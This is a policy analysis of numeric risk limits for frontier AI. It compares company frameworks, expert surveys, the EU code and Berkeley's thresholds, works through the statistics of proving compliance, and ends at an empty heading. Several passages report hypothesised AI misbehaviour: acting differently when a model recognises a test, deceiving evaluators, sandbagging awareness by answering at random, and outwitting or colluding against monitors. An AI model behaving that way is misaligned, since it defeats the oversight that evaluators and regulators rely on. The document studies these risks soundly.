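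Anthropic's policy sets a numeric threshold for capability. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if using AI to do AI research appears to have doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026. Capability thresholds are supposed to be a measurable alternative to risk thresholds, but Anthropic says that this one "has proven difficult to operationalize".

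Anthropic now also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on its own contribution being small, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These reports should give outsiders far more to examine than a promise to keep risk acceptable. But without a limit fixed in advance, Anthropic can estimate the risk first and then decide that the benefits justify it, which is one of the things Koessler and colleagues wanted limits to prevent.

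### xAI's two limits

xAI (2025) published a framework in August 2025 with two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI (2025) kept both limits when it revised the framework in December.

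The first limit looks like a 5% risk threshold, but it is the probability that a model answers a question, not the probability of harm. Suppose that an attacker needs answers to five restricted questions and that each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting one:

| Attempts at each question | Chance of getting all five answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 67% |

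Attempts are not fully independent, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. But the risk from a model that meets the limit could still vary greatly with the attacker's persistence. It also depends on the number of attackers and how much the answers help them, and the benchmark measures neither.

Results also vary with the type of test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost no harmful requests in ordinary chat, and with 1% or 2% when the user tried a jailbreak. It complied with 30% on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent. The 1 in 20 limit covered only the biology and chemistry questions, so a model could meet it and still do badly on AgentHarm.

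The dishonesty limit has even less to do with catastrophe. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post about the August version, says that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment" and calls the limits "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. That seems right, because a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass, and a model that intended to escape control might answer honestly if it recognised the test. xAI itself warned that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

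xAI did not apply the dishonesty limit strictly either. According to the same post, it played down the MASK results of its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The framework contained no exception for coding models.

xAI's June 2026 framework has neither limit. The company now considers "the scale and probability of harm" and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Two sentences in the passage describing this match OpenAI's framework of a month earlier word for word. They refer to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but xAI, unlike OpenAI, doesn't set out any tiers.

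Dropping two poor measures of risk matters little in itself, and xAI now says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for each risk, which is closer to what a risk threshold needs. But the new wording gives outsiders no way to show a breach, whereas anyone with access to the tests could have shown that xAI had broken its old limits.

### Severity without probability

Developers have been more willing to put numbers on the size of a catastrophe. In August 2025, xAI focused on events that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December, it switched to the definition in a new California law, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's governance framework uses similar figures. A cyberattack that did $5 billion in damage would count as catastrophic under this framework but not under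 OpenAI's older one, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Anthropic has moved away from defining catastrophic risk with numbers. Its 2023 policy gave figures for deaths and damage, but its 2026 policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what Anthropic calls its plain meaning and leaves legal definitions to separate documents.

A severity definition gives the number of deaths (N) for an F-N curve but not the frequency (F). A developer could turn it into a limit fairly easily by starting from an existing one. HSE's 2008 limit for several industrial sites was one accident with 50 or more deaths in 500 years, so a company that uses the 50-death definition could start from a frequency of 1 in 500 per year. For a definition that starts at 2,000 deaths, the same line (with a slope of −1) would give 1 in 20,000 per year. HSE did not design its limit for AI, and a company might have good reasons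 to choose another.

### SaferAI's scores

In December 2025 SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on the scheme by Campos and colleagues. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies: the five above, plus Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

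Stelling and colleagues assess risk tolerance by looking for the main parts of Campos and colleagues' scheme: a stated maximum probability and severity, risk and control indicators linked to that maximum through a risk model, and a commitment to pause if safeguards fall short. They also want a margin for error.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Besides omitting numbers, companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable conditions, even qualitative ones. The table shows scores for the assessment's four broad areas. The "best practices combined" column gives the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

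| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation, including tolerance | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another. Copying would help much less with risk analysis, because no company sets a good example. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere.

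Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had made commitments, without assessing whether the commitments were good or whether the companies kept them. SaferAI was marking companies against its own scheme, so a company that had rejected numeric limits after careful thought would still lose marks. The assessment came out before all five 2026 frameworks, including the one in which Anthropic dropped its commitment on absolute risk.

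The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a more recent comparison with broader criteria. Anthropic again received the highest overall grade, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. OpenAI ranked first on risk assessment because it used a wider range of tests and worked with outside testers.

### The industry's case

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), it agrees that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm. Its objection, which is also GovAI's main worry, is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, partly because AI may fail in entirely new ways and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The Forum considers capability thresholds an "effective compromise" for now. It thinks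 that risk thresholds could become a better basis for decisions if estimates improve, but that setting them would require a broad discussion of values.

The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that AI developers have to deal with deliberate misuse more than aircraft makers do. This makes past data less useful, because attackers adapt to safeguards. When developers do have numerical estimates, they often get them by consulting experts.

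Stelling and colleagues reply, as GovAI and SaferAI had before them, that a company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk. The Forum's own account of the frameworks supports this. It says that a company first checks whether a model has a dangerous capability, then decides whether the safeguards make it acceptable to deploy the model or train it further, which is a decision about risk. If estimates are too imprecise to show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000, they are also too imprecise to show that it is "acceptable", unless the acceptable level is very high.

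Poor estimates are a better reason to let a limit inform decisions without determining them, as GovAI proposes. When the range of estimates is as wide as the 200-fold range in SaferAI's ransomware model, a company could often find a defensible estimate below its limit, and the public might be falsely reassured.

A stated limit would also make it obvious when a company weakened its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They note that outsiders struggle to tell this apart from legitimate updates when companies don't list their changes and explain them. Anthropic's policy includes a list of changes and explains why it dropped its commitment on absolute risk. xAI's June 2026 framework doesn't mention the two earlier limits.

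Companies may also have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Presumably, though, it would be easier to fine a company for exceeding a published number than for taking a risk that was arguably unacceptable.

A more difficult problem for developers is whether to measure risk against a fixed standard or a marginal one, which depends on what competitors are doing. The Forum worries that a fixed standard could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others have weaker safeguards, but it warns that marginal standards can lead to "risk creep". If each new model may add up to 10% to the industry's total risk at the time, the total could reach almost 11 times its starting level after 25 releases, although no single release looked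 dangerous. Google already counts the availability of similar models with few safeguards as a reason to consider its own marginal risk low, and Anthropic allows for similar arguments in its risk reports. A company can't solve this problem by setting a limit for itself, because stopping the creep requires a limit on the industry's total risk.

### Statements by Christiano and Amodei

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the training of AI models on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also sits on the board's safety committee, which oversees safety across the company. In a statement at the time, quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the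 very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk "to an acceptable level".

OpenAI promises not to deploy models whose risk is above acceptable levels, but Christiano, a member of its safety committee, thinks the industry is heading for an unacceptable risk. These positions don't strictly conflict, because OpenAI's promise applies to each model and Christiano is warning about where the industry is going. Gibbs quotes no number for the risk or for the acceptable level, so it is impossible to tell whether Christiano and OpenAI disagree about the size of the risk or about how much risk is acceptable.

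In a lecture in Toronto that November, Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This implies a rough minimum for the risk. If cancer would otherwise cause a quarter of the audience's deaths, roughly its share in Canada, AI would have to cause more than 20% of them to overtake it. A constant risk of about 0.56% per year would add up to 20% over 40 years, and is more than 50 times the highest risk that HSE considers tolerable for a member of the public.

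Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that month in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, and a government could block risky training. Amodei also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would limit the speed of development, not the probability of harm, so officials would still need a standard for how much risk justifies blocking a training run.

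## How governments and international bodies have responded

Governments have asked AI companies to decide in advance how much risk is too much. Each company chooses its own standard, because neither the 2024 Seoul commitments nor the EU's 2025 code of practice sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Researchers have surveyed experts on who should set the limits and advised policymakers on how to set them.

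### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit the UK and South Korea held in Seoul. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They also promised, in the most extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below their thresholds.

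According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the commitments let a company define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how people will use the model. The promise to stop is strict, but the company decides what triggers it. In practice, major developers mostly chose capability thresholds.

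At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU also announced that they intended to define thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. Raman and colleagues report that in January 2025 the non-profit The Future Society and its partners were still calling for concrete thresholds to be added to the companies' voluntary commitments at the Paris summit.

### What experts think of risk thresholds

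In September and October 2024, GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed experts on thresholds for AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part. Most invitations went to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest to other AI researchers. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any of them.

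The table gives the average ratings for some of the statements that bear on numeric limits.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| There are no reliable methods for estimating the risks | 1.23 |
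| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Thresholds of any kind should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds and strict rules, such as no deployment above the threshold | 0.00 |

SaferAI, which favours strict rules, and GovAI disagree on the point in the last row. The average of zero more likely means that the experts were divided than that they didn't care. The statement was not among the five that drew the most neutral answers, so most experts probably took a side and their answers cancelled out.

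The same experts supported firm rules about capabilities much more strongly. They agreed (1.27) that a company should pause development if a model crosses a "red line", which the survey defined as a capability unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They also agreed (0.83) that it should pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't put adequate safeguards in place. Their doubts were probably less about strict rules than about tying them to estimates they didn't trust. This fits GovAI's advice to use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds.

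However, that advice got only modest support (0.54). Private-sector respondents gave an average of −0.08 to the statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, compared with 0.70 for everyone else, though they made up only about a fifth of the sample. If companies are unwilling to connect the two kinds of threshold, outsiders cannot work out how much risk a capability threshold allows.

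The lowest-rated idea in the survey was that AI companies alone should set thresholds of any kind (−1.43). Letting companies do it for now and governments later scored −1.03, and governments alone scored −0.42. Respondents preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). GovAI's preference for regulators therefore had less support than it might have expected. Under the Seoul commitments, companies set the thresholds themselves, though they promised to take input from others, including their home governments as appropriate.

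The experts showed little agreement on how to choose the level. Expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) all got similar, lukewarm support. The experts were neutral (−0.02) about basing the level on the risks that people accept in everyday life. That neutrality is somewhat inconsistent with their support for limits from other industries. HSE based its nuclear limits largely on risks that people already accepted, so a regulator who borrowed the British figures would be relying on a method that the experts did not endorse.

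None of the 98 statements proposed a level of risk, so the survey can't support any particular number. Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that this may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are desirable. An open consultation on the OECD's website gave people more room to object. Thirteen of the 45 participants discussed risk thresholds, and one complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

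Governments have been more willing to set numeric thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act includes one, and a US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, set one at 10²⁶ operations. The experts agreed (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that signatories may withdraw at any time. Under Commitment 4, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria", determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains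 that companies must define measurable, capability-based tiers of risk in advance. The code therefore requires each company to have a standard but lets the company choose the level of risk it accepts. The code is more demanding about methods. In the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art in assessing and reducing risk. Two companies could both use such methods and still accept very different risks. The Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years and may issue guidance to clarify its concepts, which could include what "acceptable" means.

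### Berkeley's recommendations

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, offer policymakers much more specific thresholds than the Seoul commitments or the EU's code. They published their report in early 2025, after two workshops with people from government, industry, academia and civil society. They define intolerable risks broadly, as including severe harm to public safety, human rights, the economy and social norms. They want regulators to establish how much harm is acceptable and developers to prove that their models stay within that limit, much as Wasil and colleagues proposed.

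In principle, the Berkeley group favours thresholds that reflect both the likelihood and the severity of harm, but most of the thresholds it recommends concern what a model can do. The table lists the main ones, and its last row gives an example of a fuller threshold.

| Risk | Threshold | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and manuals | Added help to an attacker |
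| Cyberattacks | It can help to create novel or highly sophisticated attacks | Capability and added help |
| Autonomy | It can copy itself, or it substantially speeds up AI research | Capability |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators | Capability |
| Misinformation | False outputs cause immediate, severe harm that can spread quickly | Harm, with no probability |
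| Economic disruption | It could displace so many jobs that large groups have no means to live | Harm, with no probability |
| Loss of control (example) | It speeds up machine learning by y%, and loss of control becomes z% more likely | Probability of harm, with the number left blank |

Only the last threshold concerns the probability of a catastrophe, and it uses letters as placeholders for the numbers. Raman and colleagues say that all their thresholds would ideally include an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood, but they don't propose any.

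They do give numeric thresholds for weapons. A model poses an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any stage of an attack, assuming that the attacker tries. The threshold is also 25 points when testers instead rate the accuracy or completeness of attack plans. When testers compare people with experts, a model reaches the threshold if it takes a novice halfway to expert performance and the improvement is at least 10 points.

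The 25 points measure how much a model helps someone already attempting an attack. They aren't a limit on the probability of a successful attack, because they don't depend on how many people try or on how likely an attack was to succeed without AI. Anthropic had used the same figure, a 25-point increase in accuracy, as a warning level in its own tests. Raman and colleagues regard an increase of this size as a "substantial" effect and chose it to leave a margin before a "severe" one. They didn't derive it from an acceptable frequency of attacks.

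As a result, the threshold can allow very different risks. In the earlier invented example, two groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a 10% chance of success at each of four steps. A model that raised the chance at every step to 34% would stay just below the 25-point threshold, but successful attacks would become about 134 times as frequent. The model would add 0.027 successful attacks per year, roughly 270 times the example's limit of 1 in 10,000. The threshold could also be too strict. Raman and colleagues note that a novice's access to knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. They didn't account for this when setting the threshold because reliable estimates of the risk don't exist.

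They also propose a threshold for deception, based on how often a model can correctly guess whether it is being tested or in real use. A model that can't tell should be right at most half the time. If it is right 60% of the time or more, they consider the risk of deception intolerable and want the developer to stop scaling the model up, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. They have low confidence in this threshold, partly because a model could hide its awareness by answering at random and scoring 50%.

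The report is more useful on how confident a company must be that it complies, a question that SaferAI's framework left open. It offers two options, requiring either the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the threshold. If the threshold is 25 points and a trial finds an increase of 18, with an interval from 8 to 28, the model passes on the first option and fails on the second. Raman and colleagues advise running a larger trial in such cases to narrow the interval and show more clearly whether the true effect is below 25.

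Unlike economists such as Jones, they also reject any trade-off between benefits and intolerable risks. They write that no benefit could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid such a risk. For lower levels of risk, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing risks against benefits. This resembles HSE's approach to nuclear power, except that HSE's maximum is a probability. A ban on trade-offs is harder to defend for a capability threshold, since a model could exceed it and still be very unlikely to cause harm.

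### The Oxford meeting on risk tiers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss common standards for sorting AI systems by risk. The memo on the meeting, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), recommends assigning each system to a tier according to the harm it is expected to cause, with safeguards specified in advance for each tier. It recommends defining each tier, where possible, as an "X% chance of Y harm". Several of its authors had already argued for numeric limits or risk thresholds in the SaferAI and GovAI papers, so the memo is not independent support for those papers.

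For illustration, the memo suggests that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, but it doesn't define "serious" or give a time period. Caputo and colleagues recognise that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, and that these risks are hard to add up while each company measures them differently. This is one of their main reasons for wanting a common standard.

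They would use numbers only for some risks. Cyberattacks are a good candidate because past attacks can be used for comparison, and because minor attacks with AI will probably come before major ones and provide data. Where estimates would be too uncertain, assessors should describe a set of harmful scenarios and base the tiers on how much of a scenario has come about. If even that is impossible, they should base the tiers on capabilities.

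This is a sensible way to start, but it probably leaves the worst risks without numbers. The memo cites loss of control, the risk for which Russell wants the strictest limit, as an example of a harm whose severity is hard to estimate. Waiting for part of a scenario to happen is also a poor way to detect a harm that may be irreversible. The memo does recommend safety margins that grow with the uncertainty and severity of the risk. It adds that an extremely capable model may be unacceptable whatever its safeguards if attackers can remove them, as they could at the time.

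The meeting's participants agreed that the current division of responsibility between companies, governments and outside assessors was probably not the best. Caputo and colleagues want governments and public deliberation to determine how much risk society accepts. Companies would then choose the cheapest safeguards that meet the limit, or a regulator would prescribe them. According to the memo, there is a case for prescribing some safeguards, such as protection against theft, regardless of cost, especially while nobody can reliably measure how much each safeguard reduces risk.

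### Red lines

Some officials and researchers have focused on what AI should never do. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a session with 76 experts from 16 countries, including some from the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and AI companies. They discussed which risks nobody should permit, and whether red lines against them would be politically feasible, measurable and clearly defined. A 2024 meeting of Western and Chinese scientists had already produced a set of red lines, including a rule that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses.

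Governments may find it easier to agree on a red line than on a number, because a red line doesn't require them to say publicly that some chance of catastrophe is acceptable. But tests can't prove that a model will never cross it, so a regulator enforcing a red line still has to decide how small the remaining chance must be before a company may go ahead.

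## Objections to borrowed limits and whether compliance can be shown

A regulator that chose a numeric limit would still need a way to check whether a company meets it. Critics have objected that nobody could prove compliance, that the estimates would be guesswork and that companies would misuse the results. Some also think reactors and aircraft are poor models for AI.

### Reactors and aircraft as models for AI

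A general-purpose AI model does many jobs, its developer may replace it within months, and some of its users want it to do harm, whereas a power reactor does one job and engineers know which of its parts can fail. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI developers. According to the OECD's account, participants warned that frontier AI is new, changes constantly and has few past incidents to learn from, and that its generality makes the risks hard to estimate. Others countered that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

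That reply works for setting a limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, recommended that nuclear power cause at most 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, as Khlaaf and West (2025) recount in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. He took the figure from the risks of routine living, so he didn't need a record of reactor accidents. The reply works less well for checking compliance, because AI models have no parts comparable to a reactor's pumps and valves, which have their own failure records.

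The generality of AI models is a harder problem than their novelty. Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute point out that aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, and that no test exists for a "generic" vehicle. They want assessors to judge an AI system in a specific use. This makes sense for AI that helps run a power grid, because the existing limits for grid equipment can apply to it. It doesn't help with a chatbot that explains to a terrorist how to grow a pathogen, since nobody would have submitted that use for approval. A limit on all the harm that a company's models cause would cover that use.

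Attackers are the biggest difference between aviation and frontier AI. The FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour excludes sabotage. Equipment fails more or less at random, while an attacker searches for the rare input that works. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute critique, Collman, Rogero and Brewer note that defences covering 99% of possible attacks may stop only 1% of attempts.

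Behrens and Özcan accept that no other sector resembles AI in all its key features. They compared it with nuclear power, aviation, food and drugs, and found that these share several features that AI lacks. In all four, governments decide how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that they comply, and inspectors keep checking after approval. Numeric limits are important in most of these systems, though countries rely on them to different degrees. Australia's aviation regulator uses them less strictly than its US counterpart, which helps it accommodate new technologies such as drones. Danish drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks and revise the judgement as reports come in from patients.

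They also warn that regulations and standards are not enough unless companies comply and regulators check that they do. Aviation's numeric limit was already in force when Boeing failed to tell regulators and pilots critical facts about an automated flight-control feature on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing over 300 people.

### How much evidence a limit requires

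Suppose that a system causes catastrophes at a constant average rate of λ per year. The probability that it causes none in T years is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit, an assessor needs a clean record so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

To show compliance with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per year, an assessor would need about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe, or about 47,000 if one occurred.

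| Limit | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| 10% per year (SaferAI's example) | 30 system-years |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 30,000 system-years |
| 1 in 100,000 per year (*Affirmative safety*, if yearly) | 300,000 system-years |
| 1 in 100 million per year (Russell's looser figure) | 300 million system-years |
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 3 billion flight-hours |

If the whole AI industry counts as one system, it has about four years of operating experience, starting with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Four years without a catastrophe would rule out only catastrophe rates above 0.75 per year.

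Running many copies of a model doesn't solve the problem of showing compliance. A million copies complete 30,000 copy-years in 11 days, but a clean record over that time shows only that each copy causes fewer than one catastrophe per 10,000 years. The million copies together could still cause up to 100 a year. The record is also weak evidence about newer, more capable models.

The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a fatal reaction shows that such reactions are rarer than about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a trial of that size would include no fatal reactions 74% of the time. This is one reason to keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale, but waiting for reports after release is a poor way to discover that an AI system could kill a million people at once.

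Nuclear and aviation regulators can't wait for an accident-free record either. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete 3 billion flight-hours. Engineers therefore break a rare accident into more common failures that they can measure. Ziosi and colleagues describe how nuclear engineers use fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees, which follow an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes.

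Suppose an accident happens only if two safety devices both fail, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. About 3,000 clean tests of each device would show with 95% confidence that it is at least that reliable. If the devices fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Showing this directly would take about 3 million clean tests of the two devices together, instead of 6,000 separate tests. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both devices, the chance that both fail rises to about 11 in a million.

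Independence is especially hard to establish for software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, examines systems that run several separately written programs in case one fails. It finds it problematic to assume that the programs fail independently, and concludes that statistical methods can't establish the reliability such software needs. AI developers have a similar problem when they use one model to monitor another. If the main model misbehaves in 1% of cases and the monitor misses 1% of misbehaviour, the combined failure rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the monitor's miss rate is no higher for the cases that actually arise. Collman and colleagues worry that a more capable model could outwit its monitor, or that two copies of the same model could collude.

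In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini found that combining testing, models of a system's structure and good engineering practice helped, but still left no way to validate the very highest levels of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that aviation's software standard does not rely on models that predict reliability from a program's development, because the available methods did not give results that deserved confidence. In *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, Strigini (2025) recalls that Littlewood used to ask how Airbus had turned its one-in-a-billion requirement for computer-controlled aircraft into a claimed fact. Strigini also notes that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe.

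A numeric limit can be a useful design target even if no one can prove that a system meets it, as long as engineers combine it with rules that don't depend on the number, such as the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. AI developers can easily borrow the target, but they don't yet have design rules with decades of good results behind them.

Some parts of an AI limit are testable. Engineers can measure software failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 by random testing, and have done so for a reactor's protection system. A company could send its safeguards 30,000 harmful requests and, if none got through, conclude that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such requests would. The result holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin for problems like this, including tests that understate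 a model's abilities and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave the margin out.

### Whether expert estimates are good enough

Where tests can't establish the risk, assessors have to use judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that judgement isn't good enough to justify government policy on extinction. They don't object to academics making forecasts based on judgement, and think companies may find these forecasts helpful.

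They consider three ways to support a probability. The first is past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no similar past events from which to estimate the risk of extinction by AI. The second is theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links small ones to large ones. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and politics.

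That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

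Track records can't settle whose risk estimates are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. Showing that the second forecaster is worse would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field.

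Some forecasters reply that critics of these numbers make probability judgements too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which they could hardly know without comparing the risk with and without restrictions. They would answer that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to justify the estimate. Russell, as well as Wasil and colleagues, put the burden of proof on the developer instead. The main disagreement seems to be over who bears that burden. If nobody can tell a risk of 1% from one in a million, everything is permitted under a rule that requires proof of danger and nothing under one that requires proof of safety.

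Later evidence also complicates the essay's advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts, if one trusts either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores that models reached, while experts had assigned 21%, 25% and 44%, according to the institute's summary. This is a reason not to dismiss the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk as mere bias, though it doesn't show that those estimates are right.

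How much the disagreement matters depends on the limit. In another project by the Forecasting Research Institute, people worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.12%. Spread evenly over about 75 years, even the sceptics' figure is 1,600 times Russell's looser limit, so both groups' estimates would exceed that limit if the catastrophe is extinction. Jones's limit of 4.9% lies between the two estimates, so whether it is met depends on which group's estimate is used.

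Cyberattacks have past cases to draw on, but people disagree about how to use them. SaferAI's models multiply estimates for each step of an attack. In an online exchange about this method, a critic argued that asking experts directly for the total damage would probably be more accurate. Experts estimating the total can allow for effects the model omits, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and heavy losses pushing companies to improve their defences. If AI doubles the success rate and the higher profits then double the number of attackers, damage rises fourfold, but a model with a fixed number of attackers shows only a doubling. The critic also thought that agreement on the individual steps could be misleading, because experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree about the model, which the organisers chose.

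SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier and cited older studies in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. Experts who answer a broad question may also imagine different scenarios, and a single total doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk or which safeguard would help most. SaferAI conceded that it hadn't compared the two methods and said it would like to use both. It is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

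Multiplying guesses adds no knowledge, and shared biases compound, as in the earlier example of the five assessors. Independent errors do less damage. If five estimates are each wrong by a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of nearly five. The method does let an outsider find the mistaken step and argue about it, which may matter more to a regulator checking a company's figures than a slightly more accurate total. Asking for a direct estimate of the total as well would take little effort, and a large gap between that estimate and the product would suggest that the model is missing something.

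### Low estimates and weak standards

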